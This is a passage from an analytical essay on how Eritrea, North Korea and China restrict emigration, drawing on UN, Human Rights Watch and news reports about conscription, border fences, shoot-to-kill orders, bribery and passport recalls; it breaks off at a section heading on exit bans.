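East Germany could not make Hungarian soldiers hold its citizens, and Eritrea has had trouble getting even its own soldiers to do so. This small country on the Red Sea broke away from Ethiopia in the early 1990s, and President Isaias Afwerki has ruled it since without holding a national election. Eritreans need an exit visa to leave, the land borders are normally closed, and border guards have had orders to kill people who tried to cross. Even so, the number of Eritreans living abroad as refugees or asylum seekers equals about a tenth of the population.

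### National service without an end date

Many Eritreans leave to escape national service. A 1995 law requires everyone aged 18 to 40 to serve for 18 months, but the government kept extending the term after the 1998 to 2000 border war with Ethiopia. Most people now serve for between several years and more than two decades, according to the UN refugee agency's *Guidance Note on Eritrea* (2026). Some are soldiers, and others work as teachers or clerks in civilian posts. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) cites an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 conscripts in 2019. All pupils have to spend their last school year at Sawa, a military camp, though fewer than a third stay in school that long.

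When a teenager leaves Eritrea, the state may lose twenty years of very cheap labour. The government therefore has much the same motive as East Germany had for keeping people in, and it applies its exit rules most strictly to the young.

### Who can get an exit visa

The law does not set out who qualifies for an exit visa, so officials decide. Applicants usually have to prove that they have finished national service or are exempt, and many people whose commanders have released them never receive the papers. Sources disagree about the age limits. The UN's special rapporteur on Eritrea reported in 2023 that officials refuse people of conscription age, which in practice had come to mean anyone from 15 to 70. The Home Office quotes American reporting that men under 40, women under 30 and children over seven are commonly refused. Older women get visas more easily, as do people who have friends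 in government or can pay a bribe.

Families also serve as security. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Commission of Inquiry* (2015), based on 550 interviews with Eritreans abroad, describes officials demanding guarantors and bonds of 100,000 to 300,000 Eritrean nakfa. Husbands and wives must sign each other's applications, so someone whose spouse has already fled cannot apply. One mother abroad could not get a visa for her 11-year-old daughter and concluded that she would have to find a smuggler.

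Eritrea's internal controls resemble the Soviet ones. Travellers need permits, soldiers man checkpoints at the entrances to towns, and round-ups called *giffas* catch people without the right papers. Permits for border towns are especially hard to get. But soldiers on one bus route looked only at the papers of passengers in the front seats, and few compared the photograph with the traveller.

### Prison terms and orders to shoot

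Leaving without a visa carries up to five years in prison, a fine of 10,000 nakfa, or both. Military commanders usually decide the punishment without a trial. The UN Human Rights Council's investigators found that people caught before 2010 typically spent two to seven years in detention, while conscripts and men of draft age caught later spent six months to two years. Detention deprives the government of these people's labour, and the investigators suggest that it became shorter because the camps were short of conscripts and needed the prisoners back.

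The authorities can also punish relatives. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, in which Eritrea fought, they stepped up their search for draft evaders. From 2022 they jailed parents, confiscated livestock, evicted whole families and threatened neighbours who took them in.

Reports of border killings rose sharply in 2004. Officials toured villages near the border to warn parents that soldiers would shoot children who tried to leave. One officer told investigators that his commander repeated the shoot-to-kill order in late 2005. The officer asked whether they could do anything else, and that night other officers took him to detention. The investigators also heard that soldiers killed 13 children near the Sudanese border in September 2014, and that guards shot 40 of a group of 46 people later that year.

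The orders may have softened by then. Some witnesses said that guards now had to fire a warning shot and then aim below the knee, and an official of the state youth union wrote in 2013 that the shoot-to-kill order was no longer in force. Some people who left in 2014 and early 2015 said they came under fire, but one said that nobody feared the crossing any more because the soldiers would not dare to shoot. Nobody knows how many people have died.

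### How many people left

UN News' *Thousands of civilians fleeing ‘rule of fear’ in Eritrea, say UN experts* (2015) gives the Commission of Inquiry's estimate that 5,000 people were leaving each month. Asylum figures make this plausible, since more than 47,000 Eritreans sought asylum in Europe alone in 2015, according to Africanews' *ICC hearing recommended for Eritrean gov't over rights abuses* (2016). At that rate Eritrea was losing about 1 percent of its people every year, about the same as East Germany between 1945 and 1961, before it built the Wall.

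Later figures count Eritreans living abroad rather than departures. Human Rights Watch cites a UN total of 416,857 refugees and asylum seekers at the end of 2014, which had risen to 679,346 by December 2025. The increase averages about 24,000 a year, well below the 2015 estimate. Departures have probably slowed, but the totals are not proof, because they exclude people who have since died or become citizens elsewhere. The Independent's *Home Office reveals asylum claim figures as small boat arrivals rise* (2026) reports that Eritreans were still the most common nationality among people who reached Britain in small boats in 2025.

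These numbers show that many people got across the border, but not what share of attempts succeeded. Eritrea doesn't publish how many people it catches, and investigators who cannot enter the country mostly meet those who escaped. *UNHCR Guidance Note On Eritrea* (2026), from Eritrea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, criticizes the UN refugee agency's evidence as neither rigorous nor independent, though the government has refused to let UN investigators in.

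Eritrea made peace with Ethiopia in 2018 and reopened the land border that September. Thousands of Eritreans left, and in December the government closed the border again, possibly to stop them, according to *Mobilisation after the war in Tigray* (2025), a report by the Belgian asylum office, CGRS. The old controls had evidently kept many people at home who would have left if the journey had been safe and free.

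### Walking out or paying a smuggler

People who lived near the border often needed no help. They knew the paths and where the guards stood, and some went back and forth regularly. There were no fences, so they walked through hills and forest into Ethiopia or Sudan. Conscripts posted to the border also fled on their own. Others walked much longer distances to avoid the checkpoints, and one group took nine days to get from the port of Massawa to Sudan.

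People leaving from Asmara, the capital, often hired smugglers. Before 2010, a guide to the border cost up to 1,000 nakfa. Witnesses who left in the following five years paid between 10,000 and 120,000 nakfa, depending on where they started and where they crossed. At the official rate of about 15 nakfa to the dollar, that was roughly $670 to $8,000, though the nakfa was worth much less on the black market.

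One witness told the UN Human Rights Council's investigators about leaving through Tessenei, a town near Sudan. A middleman arranged a travel permit for 10,000 nakfa, as much as the maximum fine for leaving illegally. The permit gave the witness a reason to pass the checkpoint outside Tessenei, where soldiers would otherwise have suspected an escape. The witness paid $2,000 to get out and crossed into a country that the investigators do not name. The account does not describe the crossing, but smugglers generally drove their customers to a town near the border and led them on foot past the guard posts. The permit got the witness past the inland controls, the kind of barrier that stopped four out of five people in the East German army's study.

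The Monitoring Group on Somalia and Eritrea, a UN sanctions panel, concluded in 2011 that smuggling on such a scale could not happen without the complicity of officials. It singled out military officers in the western border zone, which was under the command of General Teklai Kifle, known as "Manjus". Hedgait's *The UN Report* (2014), which reprints the passage, adds that several sources described officials working with smugglers from the Rashaida, an ethnic group in the region, to move people through Sudan to Egypt. The panel's 2012 report, quoted in Awate's *Behind Isaias Afwerki's crocodile tears about human trafficking*, found that the same networks used the same vehicles to carry weapons, and named the general again.

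The claim that smuggling needed official help is partly inferred from the scale of the smuggling, and it does not show what share of escapes officers arranged. But travellers' accounts support it. One saw his driver pay at two checkpoints, and another bribed soldiers to help him reach Ethiopia in January 2013. Guards on North Korea's border with China also took bribes. The Eritrean government did not always tolerate smuggling. In 2004 it reportedly made helping people escape punishable by death, and in 2007 it executed several soldiers suspected of smuggling, including a captain.

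### Kidnapping on the way

Eritreans who got across the border were still in danger. The number crossing from Egypt's Sinai desert into Israel rose from 1,348 in 2006 to 17,175 in 2011, according to UN figures cited in *Refugees and the Rashaida*, a study of the Sinai route. Gangs in Sinai took migrants hostage and tortured them to make their relatives pay. Awate's summary of the 2012 monitors' report mentions ransoms of up to $40,000, about sixty times Eritrea's output per person in 2023. Some victims had paid for the whole journey before their smuggler sold them on.

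Other Eritreans went through Sudan and Libya to the Mediterranean, where in 2015 Eritreans were the second-largest nationality crossing by boat, after Syrians. Traffickers in Libya, too, held many of them for ransom. According to the US State Department's *2012 Trafficking in Persons Report*, refugees in eastern Sudan feared that Eritrean and Sudanese officials were working with smugglers to abduct people from the camps there, especially critics of the government and well-known soldiers.

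A legal way out would have spared people most of this. They went to smugglers because officials would not give them exit visas, and people travelling illegally can seldom go to the police. Fear of kidnapping probably also deterred some people who would otherwise have risked crossing the border.

### The diaspora tax

Eritrea also makes money from people who have left. By law, it asks citizens abroad for 2 percent of their income, which its embassy in Washington presents as a contribution to rebuilding the country. Anyone who refuses can find it almost impossible to get a passport, a birth certificate or permission to be buried in Eritrea. People who left illegally also have to sign a "regret form", admitting an offence and accepting whatever punishment the government may later choose. The UN Security Council has told Eritrea to stop using extortion and threats to collect the tax.

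Those who pay and sign can obtain diaspora status, usually after two or three years abroad. This lets them visit Eritrea without doing national service and leave without an exit visa, but it does not protect government critics from arrest. According to 2017 figures from Eritrea's foreign ministry, an average of about 95,000 Eritreans living abroad visit each year. A young Eritrean who breaks the law and pays the tax can therefore travel more freely than one who obeys it, who may wait decades for permission.

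No reliable public figure exists for how much the tax raises. If 100,000 emigrants earned an average of $20,000 and paid in full, the tax would bring in $40 million a year, or about 1 percent of Eritrea's economy. The money emigrants send to their families is probably worth more to the country, and it eases poverty that might otherwise lead to unrest.

### Why the border leaked

The best-supported explanation is that the guards had little reason to stop anyone. They were conscripts serving the same indefinite term as the people they were supposed to catch, and MyJoyOnline, reporting on the UN inquiry, says conscripts received very little pay. A bribe could be worth far more to a guard than doing his duty. One former guard described a unit of ten men in which eight stayed put while two at a time patrolled nearby. An automated border would make the most difference to this lack of motivation,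 because sensors would replace conscripts who might desert, and remotely fired weapons would need few willing soldiers. It would do less to stop corrupt senior officers, since anyone with the authority to switch off a stretch of the system for an hour could still sell passage, probably at a higher price.

Eritrea also lacked equipment, which made its long border harder to guard. Its land borders total about 1,800 kilometres, not much more than the 1,393 kilometres that East Germany fortified against West Germany. But East Germany could afford fences, alarms and patrol roads, while Eritrea's output per person was only about $656 in 2023. Automation would help Eritrea guard the border if it became cheap enough or a richer ally supplied it.

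No technology at the border would change how other countries treat the people who reach them. Ethiopia and Sudan took in large numbers of Eritreans, which made it worth trying to cross, but that protection has weakened. Amnesty International counted more than 600 refugees whom Ethiopia forcibly returned between December 2024 and February 2025, and Egypt and Turkey have also deported Eritreans. The UN Special Rapporteur's *Situation of human rights in Eritrea* (2026) warns that gaps in the UN refugee agency's protection leave many more at risk. Even an unguarded border is of little use to people who expect neighbouring countries to send them back.

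The government probably does not secretly welcome the exodus, even though it gains from the tax and remittances and is rid of young people who might have protested. If it were content to see them go, it would hardly have punished their parents or closed the border again in 2018. More likely, it would rather keep its conscripts and takes what money it can from those who get out, while some of its officers profit from letting them leave. Automation would give the government more control over how many people left, but would not change its interest in that money. Officials could also still sell exit visas, whose holders leave through Asmara airport.

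## North Korea: the border closed since 2020

For about twenty years North Korean border guards sold passage much as Eritrean officers did. The state-run economy had collapsed in the 1990s, people were crossing into China to trade or to escape hunger, and soldiers who received little or no pay took bribes to let them through. In January 2020 the government closed the border, citing Covid-19, and it has since ended this business almost completely. South Korea counted 2,914 arrivals from the North in 2009, 1,047 in 2019, 63 in 2021 and 223 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about eight for every million North Koreans, whereas Eritrea at its worst was losing roughly one person in a hundred each year. North Korea is closer than any other country to being sealed, and its government achieved this mainly by using wire fences, soldiers and fear.

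### How people got out before 2020

North Korean law treats leaving without permission as "treachery against the nation", punishable by death. Passports and exit visas are extremely hard to get. Human Rights Watch reports in *A Sense of Terror Stronger than a Bullet* (2024) that the authorities punish whole families and communities for one member's offences, so anyone thinking of leaving has to consider what could happen to the people left behind.

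North Koreans also need a permit to travel outside their home area. For a family wedding or funeral, the applicant had to collect stamps from the head of the neighbourhood watch, a local official, the police, the secret police and the provincial authorities. This could take from ten days to more than three months, and permits for the northern border area were even harder to get. In practice people relied on bribes. One former trader travelled by train without a permit and handed inspectors her identity card with cash or cigarettes hidden underneath.

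The border with China is about 1,400 kilometres long and follows the Yalu and Tumen rivers. Parts of the Tumen are shallow enough to wade, and narrow stretches of the Yalu freeze in winter. Escape helpers, whom Koreans usually call brokers, paid the guards and arranged the crossing. They then had to get their customers across China, which does not recognise North Koreans as refugees and sends back those it catches. Noovo Info's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026) describes how Chae Yoon-seo swam a river at night in 2019 with a broker's help, then travelled through Laos, Vietnam and Thailand and flew to Seoul. South Korea regards North Koreans as its own citizens, so people who got that far could expect to stay.

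Roughly four out of five escapees interviewed in China or South Korea came from the provinces beside the Chinese border. In Hyesan, a trading city on the Yalu, people commonly say that almost everyone has a relative in the South. About seven in ten of those who reached South Korea were women. The state assigns men and unmarried women to jobs that pay little or nothing. Married women have had more time to trade, and trading took many of them to the border. Traffickers also sold North Korean women as wives in China, and some later went on to the South.

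Fewer people were escaping by this route even before 2020. Kim Jong Un tightened border controls after he came to power at the end of 2011, and arrivals in the South fell from 2,706 that year to 1,502 in 2012. A former trader remembered soldiers refusing bribes in 2013 and 2014 after ideological training. Even in the peak year, fewer than one North Korean in 8,000 reached the South.

### The order to shoot on sight

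In August 2020 the police announced a buffer zone one to two kilometres deep along the northern border. Guards had orders to "unconditionally shoot" any person or wild animal that entered without permission. The decree also imposed a curfew, which in winter ran from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m., covering the hours when people used to cross. The stated reason was that the coronavirus could spread through the air and on objects.

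Kim declared victory over Covid-19 in August 2022, but guards still had the same orders two years later, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025*. A health measure would not have needed to last so long after the emergency. The government may have feared infection in 2020, but it evidently found the orders useful for other purposes.

Guards or special forces shot dead 14 people near the border between September 2020 and July 2022, according to a count by reporters with sources in the country. The victims were apparently smuggling goods or trying to escape. The count is probably incomplete, but it is low for a border of this length, and arrivals in South Korea were falling at the same time. Most likely, very few people were trying to cross. Other reports describe new minefields and six deaths from mines near Musan in the autumn of 2023, but a second news outlet investigated and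 could not confirm the mines.

An emergency quarantine law, also from August 2020, made it an offence to fish, wash or do laundry in a river, with penalties up to death in cases the authorities considered grave. People living along the Yalu and the Tumen therefore lost their ordinary, lawful reasons for being near the water. Hungary's border guards had worried in 1989 that without a fence they could not prove what a stranger at the border was doing there, whereas North Korean guards no longer had to establish why someone was at the river.

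### Counting the new fences and guard posts

No independent researcher can inspect the border from the North Korean side, so Human Rights Watch used satellite images. It chose six areas totalling 321 kilometres, a little under a quarter of the northern border. Four had been busy places for trade or escape, and two were remote and mountainous. Its researchers compared images from 2019 with images from 2022 and 2023 and marked every visible fence, guard post, watchtower and garrison. They checked the results against 83 photographs and 8 videos, and also drew on interviews with 147 North Koreans living abroad, 32 of whom had special knowledge of recent conditions.

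| Area | Border studied | Guard sites in 2019 | Sites added by 2022–23 | New second fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinuiju | 84 km | 124 | 2,307 | 65 km |
| Chunggang | 42 km | 26 | 772 | 32 km |
| Hyesan | 37 km | 62 | 758 | 31 km |
| Taehongdan | 74 km | 51 | 1,087 | 66 km |
| Hoeryong | 7 km | 10 | 168 | 9 km |
| Sonbong | 77 km | 52 | 1,416 | 65 km |

In 2019 fences covered 230 of the 321 kilometres of border studied. By early 2023 they covered nearly all of it, and most of it had a second fence behind the first. The government had put up 482 kilometres of new fencing and strengthened another 260. The space between the two fences varied from about 10 metres in towns to several kilometres in the countryside, and in places it included farmland.

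The number of guard sites rose from 325 to 6,820. Almost all of the increase came from guard posts, small huts for one or two soldiers, which went from 38 to 6,506. The researchers' average of one site every 110 metres is based on the combined length of both fence lines. Along the border itself, there was a site about every 47 metres.

The table also shows that the government spread the work evenly. Chunggang is remote, with few inhabitants and no official crossing, and less than a quarter of its border had a fence in mid-2020. By 2023 it had gained about 18 new posts per kilometre, nearly as many as Hyesan, one of the main escape points. East Germans had looked for the weakest border they could reach. North Koreans could once do the same by walking to an unfenced stretch of river, but this is largely no longer possible in the areas studied.

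Satellite images cannot show who is inside the huts. Keeping one soldier in each of the 6,506 posts around the clock, in three shifts, would take about 19,500 men for less than a quarter of the border. North Korea has a very large army, but many posts are probably empty at any given time. An empty post may still deter people, since someone approaching in the dark cannot tell that it is empty.

The images also reveal little about how well the barriers were built. A former soldier recalled that before the pandemic his unit was ordered to build a cement wall but received no cement. The men stood tree trunks in a row, painted them with watered-down cement and reported that they had finished. A woman who lived near the border until the late 2010s remembered fences so flimsy that she could have pushed them over, and residents who tested them found no current. In 2021 Kim ordered concrete walls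 and high-voltage fences along the entire northern border, but nobody outside the country knows how much of the new wire is live. Materials ran short, and the deadline slipped from October to December. Workers built some stretches, took them down and rebuilt them a few metres away.

The researchers saw similar construction elsewhere along the border but did not measure it. Their six areas were not a random sample, so multiplying the figures by four would be unreliable. Some of the stretches they left out are wide, fast-flowing parts of the Yalu where few people could cross anyway.

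### How the government stopped guards from taking bribes

A second fence does little if the guards can be bribed. In 2020 the government sent over 2,000 special forces soldiers, known as the Storm Corps, to parts of the northern border. They patrolled it and watched the regular border guards, many of whom had long-standing arrangements with local smugglers. The Storm Corps soldiers came from inland and had no such connections.

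Punishments were severe even for small favours. In June 2020 a guard in Hyesan reportedly received three years of forced labour for helping a trader pass two boxes of cigarettes to China. In February 2021 the authorities also locked down two whole counties in Chagang province for more than a month because of smuggling and an escape attempt in which guards shot a soldier and his girlfriend. Such a lockdown gives every resident a reason to report a neighbour who plans to leave.

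A former herb trader whom Human Rights Watch calls Young Mi spoke by phone with a relative in the border area in November 2022. The relative said that a soldier who let in even a bag of wheat would disappear. Young Mi thought the fences mattered less than "a general sense of terror much stronger than a bullet or a wire fence".

Like Eritrea, North Korea had relied on badly paid guards. The government made taking a bribe much more dangerous by having other soldiers watch the guards. As far as anyone knows, it did not make the guards loyal or pay them well.

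The new fences and the anti-bribery campaign probably reinforced each other. Suppose a broker once had to bribe only one guard, who had an even chance of agreeing. If four guards, on two fence lines and in two different units, must now all agree, the chance falls to one in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Each additional guard might also inform.

Corruption has not disappeared. Residents of Hoeryong could still buy the health certificate they needed for travel in 2021, and each new approval that the authorities required gave another official something to sell. In 2022 and 2023, a few well-connected traders were still moving goods across the border, though only packages small enough to carry by hand or hide on the body, so someone at the border was still letting parcels through. But a dozen escapees with family in the North said that getting a person out had become almost impossible. An official would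 find it harder to explain a
 missing person than a missing parcel, and the penalty is presumably worse.

### Cameras and forced returns in China

Someone who gets over the river still has to cross China. In late 2017 the Chinese government tightened security on its side to enforce United Nations sanctions against North Korea's weapons programme. This made it harder for escapees to move around the border region unnoticed and for brokers to cultivate Chinese officials. Rachel Minyoung Lee, an analyst at 38 North, an American publication on North Korea, told reporters for an article carried by Noovo Info that China has since installed hundreds of facial-recognition cameras. China has also stepped up patrols and planned new detention centres along the north-eastern border.

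A North Korean without Chinese papers has trouble travelling in China even where there are no cameras, because railway stations and hotels require identity documents. Before the pandemic, brokers could avoid some of these checks by using private cars and safe houses. Facial recognition is a greater threat to brokers because a camera can identify a traveller who never goes near a police officer. The number of people the cameras have caught is unknown.

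China usually returns the North Korean escapees it catches. Human rights groups reported that it sent back more than 500 people in October 2023 alone, soon after North Korea partly reopened its borders. In *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea 2023*, Amnesty International raised concern about what had happened to people sent back. In 2014, a United Nations inquiry found that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity against people China returned. According to the Civicus Monitor, which tracks civil liberties worldwide, some are sent to political prison camps that few leave alive.

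Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist at Kookmin University in Seoul, thinks China cooperates because it prefers the Kim family's rule to the instability that a flow of escapees might cause. Hungary stopped holding East Germans once the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. China has shown no sign of reaching that point, and its help extends North Korea's exit controls far beyond the river.

### What the arrival figures measure

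South Korea's Unification Ministry publishes the number of North Koreans who arrive each year.

| Year | Arrivals in South Korea | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 | Highest year |
| 2011 | 2,706 | Kim Jong Un takes power in December |
| 2012 | 1,502 | |
| 2016 | 1,418 | |
| 2017 | 1,127 | China tightens border security late in the year |
| 2018 | 1,137 | |
| 2019 | 1,047 | |
| 2020 | 229 | North Korea closes its borders |
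| 2021 | 63 | Large-scale fence building |
| 2022 | 67 | |
| 2023 | 196 | Travel across Asia resumes |
| 2024 | 236 | |
| 2025 | 223 | |
| 2026, first half | 63 | |

The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea in the first half of 2026 was more than a third lower than a year earlier, but people who arrive in the South may have left the North many years before. *북중 접경 탈북 사실상 완전 사라져"...김정은 '대남적대' 불똥* (이, 2026) cites an official who follows intelligence on the North. He said in August 2026 that most of the recent arrivals had lived in China for at least ten years, and some for twenty. He believed escape across the Chinese border had virtually ended.

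Even if "most" means just over half, at most 31 of the 63 people who arrived in early 2026 had left North Korea recently, and the true number could be far lower. The arrivals from 2023 onwards are therefore better evidence of conditions in China than of conditions at the North Korean border.

The proportion of women supports this. Women made up 81 percent of arrivals in 2019, 37 percent in 2021 (23 of 63), 48 percent in 2022 (32 of 67) and 84 percent in 2023 (164 of 196). A sudden rise in the number of women escaping directly from North Korea would be surprising, since the fences were newer and the order to shoot was still in force. It is much more likely that women who had been living in China for years could travel again once the pandemic restrictions ended.

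The figures can also miss escapes, because someone who crosses into China and stays there in hiding never appears in South Korean statistics. Past estimates put the number of North Koreans living in China at around 10,000. A few people may have crossed since 2020 and not yet surfaced. But people in touch with relatives and brokers describe the route as closed, so anyone who crossed would have to be very well hidden, and their relatives and brokers would have to be hiding them too.

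### What stopped the escapes

North Korea's shutdown, the campaign against bribery, the new fences and China's surveillance overlapped, so it is impossible to determine exactly how much each reduced escapes. Their dates help narrow it down.

Arrivals stayed at just over 1,000 in both 2018 and 2019, so China's tougher policing after 2017 cannot have caused the collapse by itself. The fences cannot explain the 78 percent fall in arrivals in 2020 either, because Kim ordered the main building programme in February 2021 and the construction brigades reached the border that June. Escapes from the Soviet Union also fell before it fortified the border line in the 1930s. Both countries imposed control over people's movements before they undertook heavy construction.

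Pandemic travel restrictions in China and South-East Asia caused part of the drop in arrivals in 2020 by stranding escapees who had already left North Korea. But when travel resumed, arrivals recovered to less than a quarter of their 2019 level, and most of those people seem to have left the North long before. These restrictions therefore account for little of the lasting decline.

The remaining explanation is what North Korea did on its own border, with China's surveillance making a crossing less worthwhile. Escapees give more weight to fear and the loss of bribable guards than to the fences. This is plausible, since the old fences were weak and people had relied on bribes to cross. But most of these escapees left before 2020 and were passing on what relatives told them in short, guarded phone calls. The fences may matter more over time, because special forces could be withdrawn and guards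 could start taking bribes again, but the second fence and the posts along it will remain.

### Phones, informers and surveillance inside the country

Brokers need to talk to their customers, but North Korean phones normally cannot call abroad, so people near the border use smuggled Chinese phones that pick up a signal from across the river. The government jams these signals and searches for the users. In 2021 it carried out mass arrests in several border towns, and that September it began offering cash for reports of "anti-socialist behaviour", a term that covers many activities.

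Organisations that rely on such calls soon felt the effect. Calls logged by Daily NK, a news outlet in Seoul with sources in the North, fell to 30 percent of their December 2019 level between 2020 and 2022, then recovered to between 50 and 60 percent in the first nine months of 2023. Another outlet, Asia Press, had lost touch with half of its ten contacts by November 2021. Money brokers, who pass remittances from escapees to their families, suffered even more. People who dealt with them estimated that two in ten could still send money in late 2021 and one in ten a year or so later, while the usual commission rose from 30 to 50 percent. Families often used this money to pay for the next relative's escape.

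A former secret police officer now living abroad said he kept his calls home to five minutes and asked only general questions because the authorities monitor calls constantly. Between January 2020 and December 2022 he was able to speak to his family only once, because his relative could not get to the border, where the brokers with Chinese phones were.

The authorities control legal devices too. Radios and televisions receive only approved stations, and only a small number of senior officials have internet access. Under a law passed in December 2020, anyone who installs software to get around the censorship on a North Korean phone faces at least three months of forced labour. The law also punishes people who fail to report others' offences. The northern border has cameras and strips of sand that show footprints, which Lankov compares to the Soviet system.

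Most of these methods are old, and jamming, random inspections and paid informers do not need AI. Human Rights Watch found no sign that the government had to automate its surveillance to make escape nearly impossible. People who have few devices and no open internet, and who need a permit for every journey, leave less data to analyse but also have fewer ways to hide. Automation could still reduce the number of soldiers and informers the government needs to keep watching one another.

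### The fortified line with South Korea

The border between the two Koreas was never the main escape route. A demilitarised zone about 4 kilometres wide runs across the peninsula, with mines and large armies on both sides. South Korea's fence also has sensors. Only about 20 soldiers have defected across the zone since 1996.

North Korea has nevertheless been adding barriers on its side of the border with the South. In 2024, after Kim declared the South a hostile state, his troops laid new mines, cleared vegetation and put up anti-tank barriers near the border. That October they blew up the two roads that connected the countries. South Korea's military thought one purpose was to stop soldiers and civilians from defecting. The barriers would also slow an invasion, and Kim wanted to show that he had given up on reunification, so preventing escape was probably not the only motive or even the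 main one.

North Korean soldiers have often crossed the Military Demarcation Line without defecting. The Korea Herald's *N. Korean soldiers intrude across MDL around 50 times in Aug.-Sept. period* (2026) cites a South Korean lawmaker's count of around 50 crossings in August and September 2026. Its *N. Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) reports roughly 40 in the two months to late November. In 2024 South Korea attributed similar crossings to work parties that had strayed. If that is still the reason, their construction work was continuing in late 2026.

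A few people still cross directly into South Korea. In July 2025 one civilian walked across the central front and South Korean forces rescued another from the Han River estuary. That October a staff sergeant came down a path along the east coast. On the night of 23 June 2026 a soldier crossed the central front and said he wanted to defect. The Korea Times' *1 NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026) counts him as the fourth person to cross from the North in about a year. With the Chinese route nearly shut, even four people may be a noticeable share of everyone who still escapes directly. Two of the four were soldiers, who, like East Germany's border guards, may already have been past most of the barriers when they set out.

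### The sea, the war in Ukraine and work abroad

Some people leave by boat, as Gyuri Kang did in 2023 with her mother and aunt. She had watched South Korean television dramas on smuggled memory sticks and found them more believable than state propaganda. The route requires a boat, fuel and a reason to be at sea, which limits it mostly to fishing families and people who can pay them. The quarantine law also made it a crime to leave the sea border unsealed.

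North Koreans who come into South Korean custody do not always defect. In November 2026 the South Korean navy found a fishing boat carrying seven North Koreans adrift in international waters near Ulleungdo island. Officials and the United Nations Command interviewed the crew one by one. Jung (2026), in *S. Korea repatriates 6 rescued North Korean fishing crew*, reports that six chose to go home and one asked to stay. The six may have had their own reasons to return, but they also had to consider what would happen to their families if they did not.

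The government also creates chances to escape when it sends people abroad, as the Soviet Union did with its dancers and sailors. Two North Korean soldiers who had fought for Russia in the war against Ukraine arrived in South Korea in September 2026. According to 서울신문's *국정원, 한국 온 북한군 조사… 정부 ‘북향민’으로 보호할 듯* (2026), the South Korean government was likely to treat them much like other North Koreans once the intelligence service had questioned them. North Korea also sends labourers to Russia. A worker who slips away from his minders there is already outside North Korea, but he has to find someone to protect him in a state that is now a close ally of his government. Russian border troops hand back people who cross the short land border between the two countries, so the 18 kilometres of it that the satellite study covered are not much of an alternative to crossing into China.

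All of these routes depend on the government giving someone a boat, a rifle or a posting abroad. It could close them only by giving up fishing, front-line soldiers, wages earned abroad or Russian goodwill, and so far it has preferred to accept a few defections.

### What the closure did to food and trade

The guards who had let people leave also allowed smugglers to bring in goods. Traders and former officials estimated that until the mid to late 2010s, 80 to 90 percent of what North Korean markets sold came from China, including socks and toothpicks. Much of it crossed the rivers without passing through customs. A trader from Ryanggang province recalled a local saying that one smuggler feeds eleven people, among them porters, drivers, stallholders and the officials who took a cut.

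Official trade collapsed as well. In 2021 North Korea's imports were worth only 6 percent of their 2011 total, down from about 70 percent in 2019. Fertiliser imports were 82 percent lower in the first three pandemic years than in the three years before, and imports of medicines and other healthcare supplies were 48 percent lower. Grain imports almost stopped in 2020 and 2021, although the country cannot grow enough food to feed itself.

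United Nations sanctions and China's strict enforcement of them had already damaged the economy before the border closed. They cut North Korea's exports by about 90 percent between 2011 and 2018, and also hurt small traders whose goods were not sanctioned. But imports collapsed in 2020, when North Korea closed its own border and refused offers of food, vaccines and other help except on its own terms.

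Jiro Ishimaru, who runs Asia Press, told Human Rights Watch that the worst problem was lost income. People who had lived from trade had no money to buy food, even when it was on sale. The authorities were also banning home restaurants and private hiring. His contacts reported that older people and people with disabilities were starving in 2021, and in the spring of 2023 they described whole families dying in northern cities. Nobody can verify how many died, because almost all foreign diplomats and every international aid worker had left the country by March 2021.

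The government began letting freight trains in from China again in January 2022, but informal trade was still almost entirely blocked two years later. The government could admit goods through its own customs without letting people out. Families along the Yalu and Tumen rivers had relied on informal trade, so the fence that stopped escapes also cut off much of their food.

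## China and Russia: exit bans run by databases

China hands back North Koreans who flee across its border, but, like Russia, it lets most of its own citizens travel abroad. Both governments concentrate on stopping particular people, either by refusing or holding their passports or by entering exit bans in a database that officers check at passport control. These controls don't require a fence, and most travellers never encounter them.

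### Passports recalled in Xinjiang and Tibet

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, whom the government has long suspected of separatism. By October 2016 officials there were ordering residents to hand in their passports. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2016) gives the official reason as "collective management". Residents still nominally had passports, but they once again needed police permission for each trip abroad, as they would under an exit visa system. The police had wide power to examine their travel plans.

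The government had already gone further in the Tibet Autonomous Region. Human Rights Watch examined official documents, websites, news reports and social media, and interviewed 12 people from the region. It found no evidence that the authorities had issued a new ordinary passport there, or returned a confiscated one, since 2012. Nearly all of the region's three million people could therefore travel abroad only on official business. The researchers could not work freely in Tibet and may have missed a few exceptions, but if the authorities had been issuing passports normally, there would have been many traces of it.

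Controls in Xinjiang have since loosened a little. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the authorities have returned some Uyghurs' passports or let them apply for new ones, and a few families have met again after years without news. Officials still tightly control those who travel.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Recalling passports closed the legal way out. The Xinjiang police used a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to find people who might cause trouble at home or have dealings abroad. It combined records about residents from many sources and sent officers the names of people it classed as potential threats. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 13 million Turkic Muslims were living under the wider crackdown.

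Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers used to communicate with the platform. Between January 2018 and February 2019, it reverse-engineered the app to learn what information officers had to collect and whom they had to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that many of the grounds for suspicion were lawful acts, such as having travelled abroad, having relatives with foreign links, using a phone registered to someone else, and leaving one's home area without police permission.

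When a person was flagged, officers went to question them. Human Rights Watch found that some of those flagged ended up in political education camps. Others could not leave their home area or the country.

The code is strong evidence of what the police were looking for because it contains the forms that officers filled in. It cannot show how often the central system was right, or how many people it flagged for foreign links alone. But the platform gave the police early warning about people with a reason to leave. In one East German case, that warning depended on a librarian becoming suspicious of two boys with maps. The Xinjiang police could get similar warnings from checkpoint and phone records about people who had not yet planned anything.

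The authorities also imprisoned Uyghurs for contacting people abroad. This discourages families from keeping in touch with emigrants who might help with money or advice, and it keeps news from getting out even when nobody tries to escape.

### Who gets an exit ban

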